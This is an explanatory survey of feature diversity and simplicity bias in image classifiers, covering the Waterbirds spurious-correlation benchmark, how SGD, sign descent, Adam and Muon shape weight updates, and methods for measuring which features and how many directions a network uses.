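# Feature diversity in neural networks: how it is measured, how the optimiser changes it, and whether it predicts robustness

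## What counts as a simple or a diverse set of features

A neural network that classifies images computes many properties of its input, called features, and combines some of them into a prediction. Feature diversity is the number of distinct features that the network holds or uses. Of two networks with the same training accuracy, one may rely on a single easy feature and the other on several. The difference can matter when the data change, because a feature that worked in training may stop working. Much of the research is about whether the optimiser, the rule that turns the network's errors into changes to its weights, affects which features the network learns.

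A common test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and a network can do most of it using either the bird or the background. Sagawa and colleagues labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, which was ocean or lake for water and forest for land. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The background alone therefore gives the correct label for 95% of the images in each class. A network that uses the background and memorises the 240 exceptions reaches 100% accuracy on the training set, as does a network that has learned to recognise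 birds.

Ordinary training produces a network close to the first one. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, until it classified every training image correctly. On new images, its average accuracy, weighted to the training proportions, was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0%. The rare combinations have little effect on the average. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a point. A strong penalty on large weights, which kept the network from fitting every training image, reduced average accuracy only to 95.7% but reduced accuracy on the worst combination to 21.3%.

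According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the original labelling script for the Waterbirds dataset matches species names by substring, so it counts the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds because "Western" contains "tern". With the correct species list, the share of waterbirds falls from about 23% to 21.1%. A network that recognised every bird would still be marked wrong on the mislabelled species, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences in Waterbirds scores.

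The bird here is a *core feature*, which still predicts the label when the data change. The background is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label only in training. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. The Waterbirds test set has such a shift because it splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, so the background alone predicts the label no better than chance. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, usually one where relying on the spurious feature gives the wrong label. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to produce models that use the easiest predictive features and leave other useful ones unused.

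Simplicity and spuriousness are separate properties, although papers often conflate them. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) defines spurious features as "simpler" ones that do not carry over to other settings. The usual reading of Waterbirds fits that definition, with the background as the easy cue. But the core feature can also be the easier one to learn, in which case simplicity bias steers the network towards it and away from the spurious one. The paper reports such a case in images of handwritten digits with a faint pixel that gives away the label.

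A second distinction concerns where the features are. The earlier layers of a classifier compute a list of numbers, the *representation*, and the last layer takes weighted sums of them to score each class. A feature can be present in the representation but have little effect on the output. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this on Waterbirds in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary test images and 93.7% when they replaced the background with plain grey. A network trained without any birds on the wrong background went from 38.4% to 94%. The class scores were roughly the sum of a score for the background alone and a score for the bird alone, so these networks had learned to recognise the bird, but the background's score could outweigh the bird's. (The paper's list of Waterbirds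 group sizes swaps waterbird with landbird and water with land; the group sizes given earlier undo the swap to match Sagawa and colleagues, who give waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images.)

One of their control results complicates this reading. A network trained only on birds against grey, which could not have learned the link between background and label from Waterbirds, scored 75.2% on the worst group of ordinary images. That is only 1.4 points above the 73.8% scored by the network trained with the misleading backgrounds. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from clutter that the network has not learned to ignore, and worst-group accuracy alone cannot distinguish this from reliance on a learned spurious cue.

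Blanking out a spurious feature is also an imperfect test of what a network has learned, because the blank area may resemble one of the classes. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also used *decoded accuracy*: they froze the representation, retrained only the last layer on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label, and measured accuracy again. This shows what the representation contains, even if the original last layer did not use it, but not where the features came from. The Waterbirds networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may well have had good bird features before training on Waterbirds. However, Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern on other datasets without pretraining, including Dominoes, which stacks an easy image on a hard one.

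A claim about feature diversity therefore has to specify whether it concerns the representation or the output. More diversity in the output is not always better. The best Waterbirds classifier, for example, ignores the background, and so uses fewer features than one that relies on both the bird and the background.

Counting features also requires deciding when two of them are distinct. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, say that the notion of a feature is vague and lacks a rigorous definition. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, give a workable definition, in which a feature is any function that assigns a number to an input and a representation is a set of features. Let C(A) be the lowest expected loss that a linear classifier can reach using representation A. Adding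 features can never raise this loss. A contains information that B lacks exactly when C(A ∪ B) < C(B), that is, when a classifier using both can do better than one using B alone.

The definition depends on the data. In the Waterbirds training set, the background and the bird each add little information once the other is known, but in the test set they often disagree. This redundancy is also a reason to expect simplicity bias from almost any training method. Once a network has a feature that classifies the training images correctly, a second feature that is right on the same images does not lower the training loss, so nothing in the loss favours keeping it. Zhang and Bottou show this with weight decay, a mild and very common penalty on large weights. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then retrained the last layer for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.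 Weight decay raised accuracy on the original task from 91.4% to 94.9% but cut accuracy on the new task from 49.7% to 29.2%. The drop was much smaller when transferring from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 (78.9% to 75.9%), so its size depends heavily on the pair of tasks.

### Two meanings of "rich"

In the literature, "rich" can describe a network with many features or a kind of training that tends to leave a network with few. The meaning depends on which word "rich" is contrasted with.

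In "rich versus lazy", "rich" describes how a network's features change during training. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, describe lazy learning as learning without changing internal features, and rich learning as learning features relevant to the task. A lazy network keeps its hidden features close to their random starting values and fits the data mostly by recombining them. Test accuracy rises in both cases, and experimenters can move between them by changing a single factor that scales the network's output. Chou and colleagues argue that this distinction is too coarse, because very different kinds of feature change all count as rich.

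Networks whose features move during training often end up using few of them. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, after writing the correct label into the first ten pixels of every training image. In the test images, those pixels held random labels. The first network trained all its layers and was rich in the sense that its features moved. It relied on the ten pixels, used only ten of the features in its last hidden layer, and generalised poorly. The second network trained only its last layer, so its hidden features could not move. It used all of its features and the whole image, and generalised better. The setting is contrived, but it shows that rich training and broad use of the input are different things. Morwani and colleagues similarly prove that rich training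 of a very wide network with one hidden layer can produce an output that depends on a single coordinate of the input, even when many others would have worked too.

In "rich versus simple", "rich" refers to how many features a network uses. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with Adam, the most widely used optimiser, on clusters of points in which two coordinates carry information about the label. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary that uses one coordinate, while Adam learned a bent boundary that uses both and is closer to the best possible one. The paper calls Adam's solution richer. Zhang and Bottou had earlier used "rich representations" for those that keep many features, including features that are redundant in training.

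The fully trained network of Nam and colleagues is thus rich in the first sense and simple in the second. Some papers use both senses. Morwani and colleagues prove their theorem for the "rich regime", in which one feature survives, but also remark that large pretrained models "learn rich features", meaning many features. From here on, *rich regime* and *lazy regime* refer only to whether hidden features change substantially in training, not to whether they are diverse. *Feature diversity*, of the representation or of the output, refers to the number of features.

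### How each optimiser changes a weight matrix

Take one layer of a network, with its weights arranged in a matrix W. The gradient G is a matrix of the same shape whose entries tell how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent steps against it:

W ← W − ηG

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same update, but estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Each weight moves in proportion to the size of its gradient entry.

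Sign descent keeps only the sign of each entry, so that every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount:

W ← W − η sign(G)

Adam is a smoothed relative of this. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of the squared gradient, and divides one by the root of the other:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m/√v

(This leaves out a correction for the first steps and a small constant in the denominator.) Typical settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. If both are zero, m/√v becomes g/|g|, which is the sign of g, and Adam becomes sign descent, which theorists often study for this reason. With the usual settings, a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign has a small m but a sizeable v, so it moves less than it would under sign descent.

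Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the matrix as a whole. Any matrix can be written as G = UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The columns of V are directions in the layer's input, the columns of U are matching directions in its output, and the diagonal entries of Σ, the singular values, give the strength of each pair. Spectral descent throws the strengths away and sets every nonzero singular value to one:

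W ← W − ηUVᵀ

Muon does this approximately, and to a running sum of gradients instead of the latest one. *NorMuon* (2025) gives its update in three lines:

M ← μM + G

O ← NS(M)

W ← W − ηO

NS stands for Newton–Schulz, an iteration that approaches UVᵀ without computing the singular value decomposition, which would be too slow at every step. The textbook form scales the matrix X down, then repeatedly replaces it with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX. Each round leaves the singular vectors unchanged and pushes each singular value s towards one by replacing it with 1.5s − 0.5s³. Muon uses a faster polynomial of the same family, typically for five rounds. In practice, Muon updates only the weight matrices of hidden layers, and Adam or a similar method updates the rest of the network.

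In *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) put these rules into one scheme. Each rule picks the small step that lowers the loss fastest, but the rules measure the size of a step differently. If size means the root of the summed squares of the entries, the best step follows the gradient itself. If it means the largest absolute entry, the best step is sign(G). If it means the largest singular value, the best step is UVᵀ. Bernstein and Newhouse showed how Adam and Shampoo, an older matrix-based optimiser, fit this scheme, and Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) placed Muon in it in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*.

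A small example shows how different the steps can be. Let G have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its singular value is 3 in the strong direction, (1, 1), where the two inputs rise together, and 1 in the weak direction, (1, −1), where one input rises as the other falls.

| Rule | Rows of the matrix it subtracts, before scaling by η | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 and 1 |
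| Sign descent | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| Spectral descent | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

Gradient descent preserves the 3 to 1 ratio, while spectral descent removes it. Sign descent makes all four entries equal, which eliminates the weak direction, so in this case its update is less even across directions than plain gradient descent's. Adam evens out coordinates, which does not necessarily even out directions as Muon does.

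Sign descent and spectral descent coincide when the directions lie along the coordinates. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has the same singular values as G and differs from it only by a rotation of 45 degrees. Its sign matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is exactly what spectral descent gives. Unlike with spectral descent, how evenly sign descent treats two features therefore depends on how the network encodes them. This matters for the result of Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, because the two informative features in their clusters lie along separate coordinates, which suits sign descent best.

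A single step can give a misleading picture of a whole training run, so we now follow the example to the end. Suppose the weights start at zero, the loss is half the summed squared distance to a target matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the steps are tiny. In one unit of time, sign descent can move each entry by one and spectral descent can move each singular value by one. Gradient descent approaches the target along a straight line, with the strong direction always three times the weak one. Under spectral descent, both directions grow at the same speed, so the weak one is complete at time 1 and the strong one at time 3. Under sign descent, the weak direction stays at zero until time 1, when the strong one has reached two-thirds of its final value, and both finish at time 2. Learning is *parallel* when a network acquires features at the same time and *sequential* when it acquires them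 one after another, strongest first. Spectral descent is parallel here and sign descent is partly sequential. Gradient descent becomes sequential when the network has two or more layers and starts from small weights, as Dragutinović and colleagues explain, and this is one proposed source of simplicity bias.

Measurements on full-size optimisers mostly agree with the example. *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* reports that the spread of singular values in the updates is almost exactly 1 for Muon and around 12 for Adam. However, *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) points out that the Newton–Schulz iteration does not even out directions with very small singular values. Scaled to unit size, the example matrix has singular values 0.95 and 0.32, and five rounds of the textbook version of the iteration bring both to within 0.003 of one. A singular value of 0.001 grows by a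 factor of at most 1.5 per round, so it is still below 0.01 after five. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) also finds that the noise of small batches can bring sequential learning back to Muon, so results about noiseless spectral descent do not automatically apply to Muon.

### What proofs, planted features and natural data can show

Proofs, experiments with planted features and studies of natural data all bear on whether optimisers change feature diversity, and each has its own blind spot. A proof can establish that the optimiser alone causes a difference, since everything else is fixed by assumption, but the assumptions are severe. The main theorems of Vasudeva and colleagues on Adam concern a two-layer network with a fixed output layer, unlimited data and a simplified loss, and they replace Adam with sign descent. (Vasudeva and colleagues relax several of these conditions in experiments,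 and treat Adam with its averages switched on only for a still simpler dataset.)

In a planted-feature dataset, the researcher decides which features are present and how strongly each predicts the label, and can then flip one feature and see whether the output changes. This gives the clearest evidence about what a real network uses, but the result can depend on the strengths the researcher chose. When Dragutinović and colleagues brightened the pixel that gave away the label in their digit images, the advantage shifted from SGD to Muon. A result from one planted dataset supports a claim about that balance of features, but perhaps not much beyond it.

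Natural data have the balance of features that matters in practice, but nobody has a list of those features. Researchers can measure accuracy on labelled subgroups, such as blond men in a collection of celebrity portraits, or count directions in a hidden layer without knowing what they represent. They cannot identify an unnamed cue from either measure. The Waterbirds dataset falls between planted and natural data. Sagawa and colleagues controlled how often each background appears with each type of bird, but not what makes a bird recognisable or how hard that is to learn compared with a water background.

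## Testing which parts of the input a network relies on

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) swap planted features between images to see which ones a network uses. Each image in their version of the Dominoes dataset stacks a handwritten zero on a photograph of a car, or a handwritten one on a photograph of a truck, so either half is enough to determine the label. They replace the digit in each test image with one from another randomly chosen image, measure accuracy against the original label, and then do the same with the photographs. If swapping the digits lowers accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing, and swapping the photographs doesn't affect it, the network relies on the digit alone. Unlike a blank patch, a swapped half always occurs in real data, although the combination may not. But the test requires knowing where each feature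 is.

### Low-dimensional input dependence

Morwani and colleagues extended the swap to data without a list of features, by swapping directions in the input instead of regions of an image. Treat an input x as a list of d numbers. A projection matrix P keeps the component of x that lies in some k-dimensional subspace, and P⊥ keeps the rest, so that x = Px + P⊥x. A network f shows simplicity bias, in their definition, if some P meets three conditions:

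- The rank k of P is much smaller than d.
- f(Px + P⊥x′) ≈ f(x) for examples x and x′ from the data, so swapping everything outside the subspace barely changes the output.
- A separate model that trains only on P⊥x predicts the label accurately.

A network has *low-dimensional input dependence* when the rank is small and the output stays unchanged. The separate model's success shows that the network did not use something useful in the input.

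Two rules from Vasudeva and colleagues' analysis of gradient descent and Adam illustrate the swap. The straight rule predicts sign(x₁), and the bent rule predicts sign(3x₁ + |x₂|). Let P keep x₁. At the point (−0.1, 0.6), the straight rule gives −1 and the bent rule gives +1, because 3(−0.1) + |0.6| = 0.3. Replacing x₂ with 0 leaves the straight rule's answer at −1, but it lowers the bent rule's sum to −0.3, which changes that rule's answer to −1.

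At (1, 0.6), the same swap lowers the bent rule's sum only from 3.6 to 3, which doesn't change its answer. No value of x₂ can change the answer when x₁ is positive. A swap can therefore leave accuracy almost unchanged even though the rule uses x₂, so it helps to also measure changes in the scores that determine the answers.

The condition about a separate model distinguishes a network that leaves out useful features from one that leaves out only noise. Vasudeva and colleagues also ran their experiment with 18 added coordinates of noise. The bent rule then depends on 2 of the 20 dimensions, but a model trained on the other 18 could do no better than chance. The straight rule leaves out x₂, even though another model could learn something about the label from it.

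The condition also matters when one direction combines many features. Suppose that each of a hundred coordinates equals the label (+1 or −1) plus independent Gaussian noise of equal variance. The best rule adds up all the coordinates, so its output depends on only one direction even though it uses a hundred features. The rank of P therefore does not measure how many features a model uses. Removing the direction of the sum leaves only differences between noise terms. A separate model would fail on what remains, so the rule correctly does not count as simplicity-biased under the definition.

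For images, however, a separate model succeeds fairly easily. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) reports that essentially any subspace of the input, even a random one, helps to predict the labels of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The separate model may therefore find another copy of the feature that the first network already used. The feature it finds also may not be more complex than the first network's. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024), networks that could use either a linear or a non-linear feature learned the non-linear one when the linear one lay in an unfavourable direction of the input space.

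### Swap results on photographs

Morwani and colleagues tested their definition on Waterbirds, on Imagenette (a set of ten fairly easy ImageNet classes), and on just two of the Imagenette classes, a fish and a dog. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet to convert each image into 2,048 features, then trained a small network with one hidden layer of 100 units on these features while keeping the ResNet-50 fixed.

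They found P in different ways depending on the scale of the initial weights. In the rich regime, they took the strongest directions of the first-layer weights as the subspace, because these weights became concentrated in a few directions. In the lazy regime, they had to search for P because the weights remained spread over many directions. They kept the network fixed and adjusted P so that the network gave the right label from Px alone and equal probabilities for all classes from P⊥x alone.

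In the table, the change in scores is the size of the change relative to the size of the original scores.

| Data and regime | Rank of P | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after swapping P⊥x | Accuracy after swapping Px | Change in scores after swapping P⊥x | Accuracy of separate model on P⊥x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes, rich | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% | 29% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette, ten classes, rich | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% | 34% | 71.9% |
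| Waterbirds, rich | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 25% | 89.9% |
| Imagenette, two classes, lazy | 1 | 92.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% | 37% | 91.8% |
| Imagenette, ten classes, lazy | 15 | 80.0% | 68.3% | 11.9% | 56% | 77.3% |
| Waterbirds, lazy | 6 | 90.5% | 89.7% | 62.4% | 37% | 89.5% |

On Waterbirds in the rich regime, replacing 2,045 of the 2,048 dimensions with those of another image lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Replacing the other three lowered it to 62.5%. That is about chance, because 77% of the training images show landbirds, and predictions made in those proportions without regard to the image would be right 64% of the time. Swapping everything except Px still moved the scores by a quarter to a third in the rich regime, so the outputs were only roughly unchanged. Swapping Px moved them by 92% to 106%. The definition fits the lazy ten-class network worst, since swapping everything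 except Px lowered its accuracy by almost 12 points even though P has 15 directions.

These results are early, and they show less about photographs than the small ranks suggest. It is not very surprising that ten directions are nearly enough for ten classes, because the ResNet-50 had already learned to distinguish all the ImageNet classes, including these ten, and its last layer scores each class with a single weighted sum of the 2,048 features.

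The Waterbirds accuracies are averages weighted to the training proportions, so an eight-point drop on the 5% of images where bird and background disagree would account for the 0.4-point difference. The directions are also unlabelled. A model could score 95% using the background alone, so the separate model's 89.9% does not show that the discarded part contained information about the bird.

There is less evidence from deeper networks. Morwani and colleagues trained slightly deeper networks on the same features and found that the effective rank of the weight matrices, which is roughly how many directions they use, still fell during training, though less in the early layers. This result describes the weights, not the effect of a swap.

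*Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on nine language models. It replaced the part of a text's internal representation that lies in a small subspace with the corresponding part from another text. The output changed if the other text had a different meaning, more so in deeper layers, but hardly changed if the meaning was the same. A few leading directions accounted for most of the effect. This is similar to low-dimensional input dependence, but it concerns internal representations instead of inputs, and swapping the rest of the representation also had some effect.

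Swaps can also create inputs or internal states unlike any real ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this to be common across a wide range of methods that alter internal representations. The output may then change because of a part of the network that real data never activates. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that this can happen when researchers swap subspaces, while Wu and colleagues disputed how common it is in practice.

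For example, suppose the output is 2x₂ + x₃, where x₂ is always 0 in real data and x₁ and x₃ both equal the label. Only x₃ then affects the output on real data. Let P project onto the direction (1, 1, 0), and replace Px in the example (1, 0, 1) with Px from the example (−1, 0, −1). The result is (0, −1, 1), and the output changes from 1 to −1. The subspace appears to control the output, but only because the swap gave x₂ a value it never has in real data. Searching for P, as in the lazy regime, is probably more prone to this error than reading P off the weights, because the search can return any direction that has the desired effect.

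### Agreement with a linear model

Vasudeva and colleagues measured the complexity of a network's decision boundary by training a linear classifier on the same task and counting how often its answers matched the network's. They used images of handwritten digits with a coloured patch in one corner. In the training images, the patch was red for zeros and green for ones and twos. The test images had the colours reversed. The network trained with Adam agreed with the linear classifier less often than the one trained with SGD, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that the Adam network had a more complex boundary.

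This method requires no list of features, but the result depends on how the input is encoded, because a rule that is linear in the features of a pretrained network can be far from linear in the pixels. A network with a linear boundary can also use many features, for example by adding up a hundred noisy coordinates. Shah and colleagues' datasets include a coordinate along which the two classes alternate in five bands, and a network that used only this coordinate would disagree with any linear classifier on many inputs, even though it relied on a single feature.

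Two accurate models must also agree on most images, whatever features they use. On a task with two classes, if each is right on 95% of the images, they must agree on at least 90%. Reversing the patches avoids this problem, but agreement then partly measures the same thing as accuracy, because a network that relies on the digit will disagree with a linear classifier that relies on the patch.

Finally, a network can be exactly linear and still disagree with the linear classifier it is compared with, so it is better to fit that classifier to the network's own predictions. Morwani and colleagues did this within the two strongest directions of the first-layer weights, and their linear classifier matched 97.3% of their Waterbirds network's predictions.

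*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) objects that measures based on low-dimensional projections, or on how linear the decision boundary is, rely on carefully controlled datasets. This objection only partly applies to Morwani and colleagues' swap test, which doesn't need named features but has been informative mainly on features from a pretrained network.

### Inputs with conflicting features

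A researcher who knows two features and can edit them separately can test which one a network relies on by making them disagree. In the digit images of Dragutinović and colleagues, the location of one pixel indicates the label. Their conflict test puts this pixel where it would normally be for the next lower digit (or for nine, if the digit is zero). They score the same predictions once against the digit and once against the pixel, and call each accuracy the *presence* of that feature. No prediction can match both, so the two accuracies add up to at most 100%.

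Presence measures the balance between the features, not how well the network has learned either one. Dragutinović and colleagues give each feature a hidden strength in their model, and a feature's presence is its share of the total once both strengths have reached their final values. Strengths of 3 and 1 give presences of 75% and 25%, but so do strengths of 0.3 and 0.1. The training data never contain a conflict between the features, so the training loss does not directly reward either way of resolving one.

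The best-known conflict test for photographs has similar problems. Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a keyboard with the texture of an elephant. Networks trained on ImageNet named the texture more often than the shape, while humans named the shape more often. The usual score, shape bias, is the fraction of shape and texture answers that name the shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

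Kim and colleagues also found that many of these images are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from all the ImageNet classes, they named the shape in an average of 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so in three-quarters of cases they named neither. The standard scoring considers only a preselected set of classes, which raises the averages to 20% for shape and 30% for texture. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with all classes and 40% with the restricted set, for the same networks and images.

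Another approach is to remove one feature at a time and leave the others intact. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) did this with a conventionally trained ResNet-50 in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The network kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed out texture, and 83% when they disrupted overall shape by cutting the images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. It kept only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also disrupts local shape. They conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape and not on texture.

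This is compatible with the finding that networks often follow texture when it conflicts with shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes that conflict images show which feature dominates when the two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. But removing features creates unnatural images too, since shuffling adds edges where no object has them. It is also hard to remove two features equally: by Burgert and colleagues' own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. This difference may account for some of the gap between 80% and 28%.

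### The average gradient outer product

Whereas swaps and conflicts change the input by a large amount, the *average gradient outer product* measures the effect of very small changes. Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to the input, a list of how fast the output changes as each input number increases. (The gradient in the optimisers' update rules was with respect to the weights.) For n examples, the average gradient outer product is the matrix

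M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Each diagonal entry of M is the average squared slope of the output along one input coordinate. Each eigenvector is a direction in the input, and its eigenvalue is the average squared slope in that direction. If the output depends only on Px, every gradient lies in the subspace that P keeps, so M has at most k nonzero eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of M can therefore reveal that the output depends on only a few input directions, without a search for P. The calculation requires no list of features, and *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) notes that it works for any differentiable model.

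The straight rule's score is x₁, so its gradient is always (1, 0) and M has eigenvalues 1 and 0. The bent rule's score is 3x₁ + |x₂|, so its gradient is (3, 1) where x₂ is positive and (3, −1) where it is negative. If both signs are equally common, M has rows (9, 0) and (0, 1) and eigenvalues 9 and 1, which shows that the rule uses both directions, though the second more weakly. But if x₂ is always positive in the sample, M has rows (9, 3) and (3, 1) and eigenvalues 10 and 0, so the bent rule appears to use only one direction.

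Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, used M to find a feature that nobody had planted. They trained a network to detect lipstick in celebrity portraits with 90.79% accuracy, and the largest diagonal entries of M were for pixels around the eyes. When they replaced the lips in every test image with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.66 points. Replacing the eyes, using a mask derived from M, lowered it by 27.22 points. This is good evidence that the network relied more on the eyes than on the lips, because the result found with small changes to the image also held for a large one.

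The spectrum can also mislead because it depends on the units of the input. If x₂ is recorded in units ten times larger, its values shrink by a factor of ten and the bent rule needs a slope of 10 to give the same answers. The eigenvalues become 9 and 100, and x₂ now looks like the dominant feature. For the same reason, a faint pixel that gives away the label may look more important than it is. Averaging over images can also blur a feature that moves from place to place. In the tests of *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), a single map of important pixels for the whole dataset worked well in some scenarios, but in others it did much worse than a separate map for each image.

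Radhakrishnan and colleagues also proposed that training makes WᵀW, where W is the first-layer weight matrix, proportional to M. This would help explain why Morwani and colleagues could obtain P from the weights. The correlation between WᵀW and M was at least 0.97 in four tasks on celebrity portraits, but the proportionality does not always hold. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) constructs a case in which the two matrices are almost uncorrelated, and *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that exact versions of the relation can fail in non-linear networks even when the network represents the target function perfectly.

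Even a correct M describes only the network's output. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) shows that networks with quite different hidden layers can compute the same linear function and so have the same M. For example, four hidden units could compute the positive parts of x₁ + x₂, −(x₁ + x₂), x₁ − x₂ and −(x₁ − x₂). Subtracting the second from the first gives x₁ + x₂, subtracting the fourth from the third gives x₁ − x₂, and adding the results gives 2x₁. This output does not depend on x₂, so M has one nonzero eigenvalue and swapping x₂ does not change the output. But the hidden layer still contains x₂, and retraining the last layer could recover it.

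## Measuring how many directions a hidden layer uses

In the network with four hidden units just described, suppose that x₁ and x₂ are each either 1 or −1. Each of the four possible inputs then activates a different unit, always with the value 2. The matrix of activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, has one 2 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The hidden layer therefore uses four directions equally, although the input has two features and the output depends on only one. The number of directions can thus differ from the number of features, but counting directions requires no list of features, which makes it popular for natural data.

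### Effective rank, stable rank and participation ratio

The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. A direction with a singular value of 0.000001 adds as much to the rank as one with a singular value of 1, so a tiny change to the matrix can change the rank. Researchers therefore use measures that give less weight to directions with small singular values.

Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), proposed one for signal processing. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, which gives fractions p₁, p₂, … that add up to one, and take the exponential of the entropy of these fractions:

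effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

For the fractions (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), the entropy is ln 4 and the effective rank is 4. For (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the entropy is about 0.168 and the effective rank is about 1.18, although the ordinary rank is still 4. Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and that it equals the ordinary rank only when all nonzero singular values are equal. Multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant does not change the effective rank.

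The *stable rank* is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of these squares. The *participation ratio* starts from the covariance matrix of the activations, whose eigenvalues λ are the variances along its main directions:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) state in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that when the participation ratio is D, the D largest eigenvalues typically account for 70–80% of the variance.

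Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, use a second version of effective rank. They square the singular values before turning them into fractions, which gives strong directions more weight. The table compares the four counts. For the participation ratio, the eigenvalues are the squared singular values.

| Singular values | Effective rank | Effective rank from squares | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
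|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 four times | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 3.36 | 2.28 | 1.77 | 1.38 |
| 0.97, then 0.01 three times | 1.18 | 1.003 | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| 10, then 1 a hundred times | 89 | 20 | 4.0 | 2 |

For any matrix, the counts never increase from left to right, and they can differ greatly. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

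The last row follows an example from *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024). The matrix is diagonal, with one diagonal entry of 10 and a hundred of 1. Deleting the column with the 10 raises the stable rank from 2 to 100, whereas deleting a column cannot raise the ordinary rank. In a hidden layer, one unit with large activations could mask a hundred others in the same way.

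### Weights and activations

Papers also differ in which matrix they measure. Morwani and colleagues found low-rank weight matrices in the rich regime. They contrast this with Huh and colleagues' (2021) finding of low-rank activations in networks on some synthetic datasets, both before and after training. Ruan and colleagues measured the effective rank of activations, stacking a layer's hidden states for all evaluation examples into one matrix. They interpret Muon's generally higher effective rank as a sign of more diverse features.

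Counting directions in the weights and in the activations can give opposite results. Suppose each unit in a layer computes the positive part of x₁ − b, with a different threshold b for each unit. All the weights point along x₁, so the weight matrix has rank 1. But no unit's activation is a weighted sum of the others, so with enough inputs the rank of the activation matrix equals the number of units. A high count in the activations can therefore come from a single input feature. Conversely, if all inputs lie along one line through the origin, the matrix of products of weights and inputs has rank 1 even if the weight matrix has full rank.

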